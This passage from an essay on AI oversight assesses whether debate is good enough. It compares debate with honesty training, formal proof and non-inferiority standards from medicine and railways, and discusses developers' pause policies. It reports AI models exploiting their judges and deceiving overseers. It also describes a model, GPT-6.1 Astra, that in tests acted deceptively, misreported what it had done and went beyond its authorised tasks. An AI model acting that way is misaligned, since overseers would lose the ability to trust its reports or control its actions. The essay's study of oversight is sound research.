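*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) summarises several older results that supported this hope. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples could do about as well as training on hard ones, and Sun and colleagues found that a reward model trained on easy problems could supervise training on hard ones. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that labels from a weak model could bring out stronger abilities in a strong model, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

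Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the results on easy examples. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models per benchmark, using a formula from educational testing. The formula gives a model a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

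Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, models trained on the easiest level did well on the levels just above it but much worse about halfway up the scale. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, some models did worse than they had without training. Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated how well training carries over to questions of different difficulty, partly because those studies relied on human ratings, which turned out to have little to do with how hard questions are for models.

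This is strong evidence against the idea that training a model on easy problems teaches it to solve hard ones. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model that already represents F as false needs no new ability to report that. Casademunt and colleagues' results are more relevant to honesty, because training their censored models on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the censored topics, was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers.

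It is difficult to know whether honesty has carried over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers can't directly measure generalisation to tasks they can't evaluate. They would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it. A human simulator would pass every test on questions people can answer, and then tell the judge that the argument for F was convincing.

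*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes getting better answers from a model by varying the quality of oversight during training and letting the model's answers depend on it. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned how its answers should change as oversight improves, it may reveal knowledge that ordinary evaluators couldn't have checked. But people can't provide examples of ideal oversight on questions that are beyond them, so the method still depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

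### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof can expose an error that no model has detected. In a language such as Lean, a prover writes out a claim and its proof in full, and a small program checks every step. If the dishonest debater had to defend F this way, she would have to prove all 1,024 leaves, and she couldn't prove the false one as long as the underlying axioms were consistent. Her proof would fail even if nobody knew which leaf was false, or that F was false.

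Formal proof also settles the RSA-2048 dispute. The honest side can prove that the primality test is correct and run it on the number. The dishonest side can't prove both that there are no factors below X and that there are none above it. Each side may still say that the other has made a mistake somewhere, but the judge no longer has to consider that claim.

Barnes and Christiano suggest having a model check both sides' complete arguments. This is similar to formal checking, but a model trained to imitate human judgement can miss a subtle error that a formal checker would reject. Arcadia's experiments with Lean proofs didn't compare debate with formal checking.

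Formal proof has two important limits. First, a failed proof doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Most of what experts know has no formal proof, so a judge who insisted on one would reject nearly everything they told her. Second, a person still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended. That is much easier than checking the proof, but often the important question can't be stated formally at all. A prover could show that the code in a social science paper computes its averages correctly, but not that the people in the survey were representative, or that the researcher hadn't tried hundreds of subpopulations before choosing one to report.

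### Whether there is a working method

When a model knows that the conclusion is false, no general method has yet beaten debate on obfuscated arguments, but none of the studies discussed here has tested one against debate. Probes and honesty training are the strongest candidates, because both have recovered facts that models were withholding. If either stayed accurate enough on obfuscated arguments, debate would be worse than an available alternative, and the comparative defence would fail. Researchers could test this now with questions like the one about RSA-2048. Imitative generalisation is still a proposal, and amplification's weakness is too similar to debate's for it to count as a counterexample.

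When no model knows where the flaw is, formal proof is already better than debate for claims that a prover can formalise and prove in full. The premise that every other method fails on the same questions is false for part of mathematics and for some claims about software, but it is true for most scientific and practical questions. Eliciting beliefs can't help with those, amplification depends on a lucky choice of subquestions, and none of the other candidates supplies the missing knowledge. Debate may well be no worse than these methods on such questions, but only because none of them works.

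## When matching an existing safeguard is enough: medicine, railways and negligence law

Regulators sometimes approve a new drug or metro line because it is about as good as an old one. "No worse than the alternatives" can therefore be a respectable argument, and the people who judge it in these fields have written down the conditions for accepting it.

### When two drugs do equally well

The simplest way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to some patients, give a placebo to others, and see which group does better. Researchers usually can't do this when an existing drug prevents death or permanent injury, because the placebo group would have to go without it. Instead, they run a non-inferiority trial, in which they try to show that the new drug isn't worse than the existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains when it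 accepts such trials in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

Despite its name, a non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new drug works, even if it works less well than the old one. Earlier trials have shown that the old drug is better than a placebo, so a drug that comes close enough to it should beat a placebo too.

This reasoning fails if the old drug had no effect in the new trial. Suppose an infection clears up in 60% of patients whatever they take. In a trial comparing two useless drugs, about 60% of each group will recover, and if the trial is large enough, the new drug will pass. A placebo group would expose the problem, because about 60% of those patients would recover too.

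A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If one drug does better than another in a trial, that difference shows the trial has assay sensitivity. The international guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a result showing no difference provides no such evidence, so researchers have to find it elsewhere.

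The evidence that the old drug works comes mainly from earlier trials in which it reliably beat a placebo. For depression, anxiety and angina, even drugs that undoubtedly work often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials, so matching one of them may not show that a new drug works. The new trial also has to resemble the earlier ones. ACE inhibitors, for example, repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the standard drugs of the time. Patients now take other drugs as well, and the FDA points out that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would still have that effect.

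Careless research is especially dangerous here. If patients forget their pills or doctors record the results badly, the measured difference between two treatments tends to shrink. This makes it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo, but can make it easier to show that it is no worse than another drug.

### How much worse a new drug may be

The margin can't be larger than the old drug's effect, because a drug that was worse by that much might do nothing at all. The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug for heart attacks that researchers compared with an older one, streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA assumed a benefit of only 2.1 points and decided that patients shouldn't lose more than half of it, which made the margin 1.05 points.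 The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

Some people objected that American drug law doesn't require new drugs to be compared with old ones, so the FDA shouldn't insist that a new drug keep at least half of the old drug's benefit. The FDA replied that it is unethical to deny seriously ill patients an effective treatment, and that a new drug which loses most of the benefit is usually unacceptable for the same reason. A trial can still succeed if it shows that the new drug is worse than the old one, provided the loss is smaller than the margin the trial allows.

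Small permitted losses can add up when each new drug is compared only with the one before it. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a placebo cures 70%. A second drug cures 78% and passes a comparison with the first, a third cures 76% and passes a comparison with the second, and so on. The fifth successor cures 70%. No comparison found a loss of more than two points, but together the losses equal the antibiotic's entire ten-point effect. If each drug instead kept half of its predecessor's effect, the fifth successor would keep about 3% of the original effect.

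These are worst cases, since a drug that really loses the whole margin will usually fail its trial. But there is a simple remedy, which is to compare each new drug with one that has itself beaten a placebo. The FDA requires a comparator with a well-defined effect, and its most obvious candidate is a drug already tested in placebo-controlled trials. The European Commission (2013) addresses the same problem in its regulation on railway risk. When a railway changes part of its system, it should consider all the safety-related changes to that part since the last full assessment, because several small changes may together be significant.

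### Three rules for railways

French law requires every new metro, tramway or similar system to be at least as safe overall as existing comparable systems. This principle is called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), though engineers also call it GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply it in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

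Designers may use a comparison with an existing system when no relevant technical standard covers the case. The reference system must do a similar job under similar conditions, so designers must compare a metro with another metro and a tramway with another tramway. It must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Designers must also identify every difference between the two systems, and deal with or justify any gap between the old system and current standards. STRMTG adds that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system can't justify putting a new system into service.

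"Overall" allows some trade-offs but not others. Better protection for pedestrians can't make up for a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires, which can harm many people at once. Designers also can't count the safety gained when people switch to the new line from more dangerous road transport. STRMTG thinks counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

This is very close to an argument for debate, that developers will supervise their AI systems somehow and would otherwise use something worse. People who leave their cars for the tram may really be safer, and so may developers who switch to debate from a worse method. STRMTG's rule is compatible with this kind of benefit, but it stops a builder from using the dangers of the road to justify a less safe tramway.

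Britain requires railway companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under this approach, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), companies ask what further precautions would achieve and what they would cost. As van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, describes it, the cost of a measure usually shouldn't outweigh the safety it can achieve. A third approach puts a fixed ceiling on the risk to any one person. Taken separately, these rules can give different answers about the same line:

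| New line | At least as safe (GAMAB) | Reasonably practicable | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as a good existing line, but without a cheap extra safety device | Passes, unless the device has become standard | Fails | Passes if the risk is below the ceiling |
| As safe as a dangerous existing line, with no affordable improvement available | Fails, because the reference is unsatisfactory | Passes | Fails if the risk is above the ceiling |
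| Slightly less safe than an excellent existing line, and very expensive to improve | Fails | Passes | Passes if the risk is below the ceiling |

Railways can combine the rules. According to Global Railway Review, the Swiss railway company SBB first checks whether the risk that a signalling hazard poses to an individual is within an upper limit. It then weighs the cost of further precautions against the total risk, using a monetary value for preventing a death. An improvement is therefore worth making if its cost is justified, even when the risk to an individual is already below the limit.

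### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when they lost two in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which could have warned its crew of the storm in time. According to the Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), their owner argued that neither tug had any duty, "statutory or otherwise", to carry one.

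The trial judge rejected this partly because so many tugs on that coast used radio that the practice was almost universal, according to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*. On that reasoning, the owner was at fault for falling below the industry's usual standard. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, agreed that the tugs were unseaworthy but saw no general custom of carrying radios, since only some tugs had them. He still held the owner responsible because a radio cost little and could bring in weather forecasts twice a day, which a tug towing a long string of heavy barges badly needed.

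Some courts had treated following the industry's standard as sufficient care. According to Casebriefs' *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand answered that courts must set a standard consistent with prudence and proper caution. Other companies' practices may be good evidence of what is practicable, but they don't determine how careful a company has to be.

### Whether debate meets the conditions

Across medicine and railways, four conditions make "as good as what exists" a reasonable ground for approval:

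1. The existing safeguard has a proven effect in circumstances like the ones in question.
2. Somebody has decided in advance how much worse the new one may be, and the limit is smaller than that effect.
3. People have used the existing safeguard for long enough to learn how it fails.
4. The activity is one that society already accepts at its present level of risk.

The last condition is mostly implicit. A regulator who compares a new metro with an old one assumes that running metros is acceptable and that the old one is safe enough to keep running.

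Debate could meet all four conditions for some ordinary work. If a company already has experts who review code they understand, it can measure how many bugs they catch, set a margin and learn from failures after release. A debate that catches nearly as many bugs for much less money might then be a reasonable replacement for their review.

But the comparative defence also has to cover obfuscated arguments and reasoning beyond the judge's ability, where the alternatives have no proven effect. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges, the consultancy group finished at 48.8%, so a method that merely matched it would have done no better than chance.

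Oversight researchers can avoid this problem more easily than drug researchers. Their equivalent of a placebo is a coin toss, and comparing a method with one in an experiment harms nobody. When they know the right answers, they can measure how far each method beats chance, so they have no reason to report only that debate matched another method. They could also borrow what the FDA calls an add-on study, in which every patient receives the established treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. For debate, every case would go through the usual checks, then half the cases would be debated and the judge would get extra time on the other half. This would show whether debate adds anything to the checks developers already have.

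A margin is harder to carry over from medicine. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged Carro and colleagues' debates, its accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Since chance is 50%, it kept about 82% of its advantage over guessing. Ignoring sampling error, that would satisfy a rule like the one for reteplase, which allowed the loss of up to half the benefit. But the judge's error rate rose from about 15% to 21%, so it made roughly 43% more mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those mistakes.

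Experiments also have to be large enough to rule out a loss bigger than the margin. Suppose one group of judges answers 100 questions alone, another answers 100 after debates, and each gets 70 right. The 95% confidence interval still allows debate to be nearly 13 points worse. If both groups again scored 70%, researchers would need about 4,000 independent answers in each to rule out a loss of two points. So an experiment that finds no significant difference between debate and direct judgement hasn't shown that debate is no worse.

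The condition about experience is the hardest to meet. Train derailments are obvious, so two years without an accident or near-accident is informative. But if a judge accepts an obfuscated argument, the error may go unnoticed, because the code may run or the paper may look convincing, and the damage may occur much later or somewhere else. A clean record could therefore mean either that debate caught the errors or that nobody did. To find out which, developers would have to plant known errors, and these may be easier to find than the ones a capable model produces.

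Society also hasn't accepted relying on AI reasoning that nobody can check in the way it has accepted metros. French regulators already have a procedure for new technology with no suitable precedent. In *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), its guide to driverless road transport, STRMTG requires a driverless system to be compared with another driverless system, with possible exceptions for shared components. If no comparable system exists, the designers can carry out a specific safety study instead. For railways, STRMTG explicitly requires the risk analysis in such cases to show that the system meets a preset safety target. A developer who followed this approach couldn't justify using debate for unprecedented tasks just by comparing it with amplification or consultancy.

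The comparison with *The T.J. Hooper* is less damaging to debate, because the tug owner could have bought a radio, whereas no available tool finds unlocatable flaws. The case does apply to easy precautions that developers already have, such as having the judge write down her own answer before the debate. A developer who omits them can't defend that choice by showing that every other developer omits them too.

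The analogy with medicine and railways is too favourable to debate, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. Trains don't adapt to the signalling, and although bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, they don't adapt to the trial that approved it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, direct judgement deteriorated because the model learned to exploit the judge, so even the comparator's effect changed. A result from one model may therefore not hold for the next. If a developer checks only that each year's oversight is nearly as good as last year's, the oversight can lose all its effect without ever failing a comparison.

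## What the comparison leaves out: declining to rely on the system, and false reassurance

The comparative defence ranks ways of supervising an AI system on some question, but leaves out the option of not acting on the system's answer. Developers could decide the question without the system, use the system only for work that people can check, or wait for better oversight, just as a tug owner who can't get a radio can keep the tug in port.

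### When the best method is worse than none

In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, the judge again has her usual 70% accuracy. Each good proposal she approves counts as a gain of 1, and each bad one as a loss of 10, 20 or 40, depending on how much harm we assume it does.

| Policy | Good approved | Bad approved | Net gain if harm is 10 | If harm is 20 | If harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
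| Judge everything directly | 630 | 30 | 330 | 30 | −570 |
| Debate, then judge the unsettled proposals directly | 765 | 24 | 525 | 285 | −195 |
| Debate, then approve only what it settles | 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Debate followed by direct judgement beats direct judgement alone in every column, so the comparative defence is true. But if a bad proposal does 40 times as much harm, either method leaves a developer worse off than turning down all 1,000 proposals. Debate breaks even at a harm of about 32. Above about 13, the developer would do better by approving only the proposals that debate settles.

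That restricted policy looks safe only because the judge in the example always knows which debates are unsettled. If the judge mistook the debates on nine of the bad proposals for settled ones and approved those proposals, even the restricted policy would do net harm if the harm from each bad approval were more than 50 times the benefit from each good one.

Developers can avoid this problem by instead limiting the system to tasks that a person or a formal checker can verify. They choose these tasks in advance, so nobody has to recognise obfuscation in a transcript. But they lose the system's help with most scientific and practical questions, which are the ones debate was meant for.

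A developer who waits loses whatever the good proposals would have brought in the meantime, and waiting only makes sense if something is likely to improve. There was progress on obfuscated arguments, but it was slow. A developer who started waiting in December 2020 would have waited more than four years for prover-estimator debate, which still doesn't help with long arguments in which every step has to be right. But a developer who waits can usually approve the proposal later, whereas approving a harmful proposal may be impossible to undo.

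### The reply that somebody else will go ahead

A defender of debate can reply that all these options involve large losses, since turning down AI research means going without its results, including those on safety. That is true, and the table already includes this loss, because a developer who approves nothing loses every good proposal. The loss is a reason to use debate when bad approvals do moderate harm, but it doesn't justify leaving the option of declining out of the comparison.

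The defender can also argue that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will take the lead and the harm will happen anyway. Suppose only the leading developer's system could cause a catastrophe, and the chance is 2% if a careful developer leads and 5% if a careless one does. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 5% multiplied by the chance that the careless one takes the lead. Stopping is therefore safer if that chance is below 40%. The argument from competition depends on how likely the careless developer is to take the lead, and people who make the argument often treat this as certain.

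The argument is also about stopping development. A company that refuses to let a debate settle whether a new training process is safe, and instead has its own researchers spend a month on the question, delays one decision by a month but doesn't stop development. If it had to do this for hundreds of decisions, the delays could add up to something like a pause, but the defender would have to show that they do.

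### How Anthropic treats its competitors' behaviour

Anthropic has written the argument from competition into its rules. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks used to include a commitment to pause. Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

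Its commitments about the most capable models, those that could dramatically speed up AI research, now depend on what competitors do. A separate commitment covers any competitor's better safeguard:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
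| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

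The last row isn't in Anthropic's own table. It covers the case the other three leave out, which is also the case the argument from competition is about. Anthropic commits to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it warns that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. When Anthropic is uncertain, it therefore tends to end up in the row with no commitment.

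Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026 without changing these commitments. The July edition also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but nobody outside the company can predict from this when it would pause.

People disagree about whether the old policy had bound Anthropic. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have thought it had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post replied that the old text clearly presented the policy as unconditional,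 and that making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter has a point, and it applies to any promise not to use a system, because outsiders can rely on such a promise only if the developer will keep it even when doing so hurts its business.

Anthropic does put conditions on its use of "marginal risk analysis", its term for the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve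 the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

This argument uses comparison more carefully than the comparative defence of debate does. Anthropic would have to admit that the risk was high while arguing that it should go ahead anyway. Someone who says only that debate is no worse than amplification hasn't admitted anything about how often either one fails.

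### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held models back several times in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down that summer: OpenAI's agents had been involved in a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, its own safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.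 Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. It had improved in other ways; NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it gave up less often when a task became hard.

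OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standard for release and shelved it. It didn't argue that the model was acceptable because competitors' models were no better, and it accepted a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic released a new model on the same day. So even a company with close competitors can decline to use a system.

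However, the case is a limited guide to obfuscated arguments. The tests had revealed a specific problem, and OpenAI could keep offering the earlier model while it trained the new one further. If a debate ends with a long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, there is no failed test to point to. A company that won't release a model it has caught misreporting its actions might still approve a research proposal with a flaw nobody can locate, because nothing about the proposal looks wrong.

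Both companies still treat holding back as possible. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes it as part of how the company meets its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report from December 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Delays of two and six weeks show that competition leaves some room for caution, but they are poor evidence about whether either company would wait a year.

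OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared standards to reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Every developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The standards are meant to keep developers who put safety first from falling behind for doing so, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that pausing the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models in September hurt the company competitively.

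They also want limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, which could be raised as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. This is very relevant to debate because Engels and colleagues found that oversight succeeded less often as the gap between the overseer and the system grew. Limiting that gap could make an existing method good enough without changing the method. A ranking of oversight methods for one system can't include this option, because the limit changes the system.

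The proposal would be difficult to put into practice. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits.

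Others object to slowing down at all. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports President Trump's argument that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, worries that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to write the rules for everybody else and so protect their position. Some lawyers have warned that coordination between the leading developers could break American competition law. These objections concern a slowdown across the industry and have little bearing on whether one company should let a debate decide one of its own questions.

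### Whether a partial method can do harm

If a developer does consider not relying on the system, its decision may depend on how safe debate seems, and debate research may make debate seem safer than it is. Rohin Shah and a critic argued about this in the comments on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a post in which Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel, Shah and colleagues presented their experiments with debate.

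The critic's guess at the time was that debate research does more harm than good, mainly because of the risk that people lose control of AI altogether. The argument relies on risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel safer. Researchers tend to fix the problems they understand. If most of the danger comes from problems they don't understand, their work will lower the perceived risk much more than the actual risk. The critic said that "being over-cautious around fire doesn't stop us from drowning", meaning that overestimating one danger doesn't make up for underestimating another.

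False reassurance could cancel a real improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer relies on AI research for 100 decisions and 10% of them contain a serious error. Debate reduces the rate to 8%, which leaves eight errors instead of ten if the number of decisions stays the same. But if the developer feels safe enough to make 150 decisions this way, there are 12 errors. At these rates, increasing the number of decisions by more than a quarter leaves more errors than before, although the additional decisions may also bring benefits.

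Shah replied that this argument "Proves Too Much", because it would imply that most safety work in other fields did more harm than good, which is clearly wrong. He gave seat belts as an example, guessing that the people who introduced them didn't spend much time worrying about risk compensation. The critic agreed that safety work elsewhere had usually reduced risk, but thought AI was different. Developers can build AI systems without understanding them. A single failure could be unrecoverable, so people may not get the chance to correct their estimates. And each generation of systems can do new kinds of things, so experience with the last one is a poor guide.

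The critic worried about companies and governments more than individual users, the equivalent of drivers who speed up because they are wearing seat belts. The critic was especially concerned about well-informed people who are only slightly overconfident. They might move faster, trust systems in unfamiliar situations, or stop pressing for stronger safety measures and international coordination.

Shah answered that some of these are opportunity costs, which arise when a weak measure reduces the will to adopt a stronger one. Risk compensation, by contrast, means that people take more risks because they have a safety measure. He considered the opportunity-cost effect very weak, because he thought the world would push ahead with AI at about the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped. He also doubted that much stronger measures were feasible. He gave a complete ban on advanced AI research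 less than a 5% chance, and said that his estimate should probably be below 1%. He thought there was far less than a 1% chance that developers would soon build transformative AI using the strictest versions of Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that aims at formal guarantees of a system's safety.

The critic didn't think these numbers were foolish. The two disagreed mainly about how necessary the stronger measures are. The critic thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that, without a huge slowdown, a low-risk way to solve alignment with the help of AI systems exists. Even leaving aside the most reckless developers, the critic hesitated to put the chance that people would find and follow it as high as 10%. With 25 years to get things right, the critic would have favoured most hands-on technical work, including debate.

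They disagree mainly about whether technical work can reduce the risk much on its own. Shah accepted that if catastrophe is very likely without enormous coordination, whatever technical researchers do, then much technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. But he doesn't believe the premise. The critic called catastrophe likely but not inevitable, and expected that the technical work people could realistically do in time would leave some fatal problem unsolved.

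How strongly the threat to a ban counts against debate research depends on how likely a ban is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a ban, and a ban would remove it entirely but has a 1% chance of happening. The overall risk is then 19.8%. If debate research destroyed any chance of a ban but had no other effect, the risk would rise to 20%. The research would therefore be worthwhile if it made AI systems safe enough to lower the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a ban had a 10% chance, the research would have to lower the risk by more than two points. Since the critic largely accepted Shah's low odds for a ban, the threat to a ban is by itself a weak reason to oppose debate research, unless the research achieves almost nothing.

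Shah's reply is less convincing for measures smaller than a ban. Keeping AI out of a particular decision, holding back a model, or delaying a training run for several weeks is far more likely than a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of these things in 2026. If debate made developers feel safe enough to skip such steps, the loss could be considerable.

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after incidents and worrying test results, which also gives some support to the critic's view that perceived risk affects what developers do. This doesn't contradict Shah directly, because he was talking about what would happen if safety research stopped, and an incident is a much stronger signal than a missing research programme. But it suggests that false reassurance would be most dangerous where failures give no warning. People can find out whether seat belts work by counting deaths in road accidents, but an obfuscated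 argument that fools the judge may never produce the kind of warning that made OpenAI slow down.

No experiment discussed here has measured whether debate makes developers rely more on AI systems, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could start by asking developers how often they think a method fails, then comparing their answers with the method's measured failure rate on planted errors.

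The critic also asked, more modestly, that safety teams whose real view of a method is "this isn't great, but it's probably the best we can get" say so clearly and loudly. Otherwise, most government officials who see teams at several companies working on the same method will conclude that experts expect it to make AI acceptably safe. They are unlikely to guess that the researchers consider it inadequate but see no hope of anything stronger.

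Shah's arguments are reasons to continue debate research, and researchers can do so while being open about its limits. Barnes was already open about debate's limits when she spoke to Filan in 2021. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge high absolute risk applies the same principle to whole models. A team that defends debate as no worse than the alternatives could likewise state how often debate leads to bad work being approved and which decisions the team wouldn't use it for.

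## A standard based on what the system knows

To argue that debate is good enough, and not merely as good as something else, a developer needs an absolute standard, one that doesn't depend on how well other methods work. Under one family of such standards, oversight is adequate if the overseer can learn everything the supervised system knows that is relevant to the decision.

Barnes and Christiano had this kind of standard in mind when they reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Their goal was to "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". More precisely, if a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a problem, the oversight mechanism should favour that answer while needing only a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation by the model.

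### Why knowledge might be enough

Suppose an AI system recommends a change to a company's backups that will delete customers' data. If the system doesn't realise this, the harm comes from incompetence, and an overseer couldn't discover the deletion by learning what the system knows. If the system foresees the deletion and recommends the change anyway, the harm comes from misalignment. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would foresee it too, so she could refuse the change and train the system not to recommend others like it.

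Barnes and Christiano were concerned with the second kind of harm, so they wanted a model to report the expected consequences that led it to recommend a plan. Barnes gave Filan another reason, the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that if a model knows something it could use to pursue its own goal, people who learn the same thing can use it to stay in control.

### Being better informed than the system

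Before the physics debates, Christiano tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to know everything a system knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls this property "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to signal that the definition is preliminary.

He first has to establish what the overseer and the system each believe. He asks the overseer, which could be a judge together with a whole debate. The system's answers may not reflect what it has worked out, so he allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, we can say the program knows the number is prime.

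He then needs a way to tell which side is better informed. He can't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact can make some of a person's other estimates worse. Instead, he imagines a third party who compares the two. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E₁ is the overseer's expectations, E₂ the system's and E the third party's. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any simple fact about what the two sides believe. In other words, the third party still trusts the overseer's estimate, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the overseer thinks a plan has a 10% chance of leaking data, and the system thinks the chance is 60%. If the third party hears both figures and settles on 10%, she thinks the overseer has already accounted for everything useful the system knows,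 but if she moves towards 60%, she thinks the system knows something the overseer has missed.

An overseer is ascription universal if it dominates every system in this way, under every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs. No fixed overseer could do this, because a more sophisticated system is always possible. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the system, but wants it to be only slightly more powerful than the system. If a system proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, a universal overseer would know about the backdoor. Christiano didn't expect any of the practical forms of debate or amplification he listed to be universal without extra mechanisms.

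This standard compares the overseer's knowledge with that of the system she supervises, not one oversight method with another. If debate and amplification both leave the overseer less informed than the system, both fail. The standard becomes harder to meet as systems learn more, so a form of debate that is adequate for one model might not be for its successor.

### One counterexample is enough

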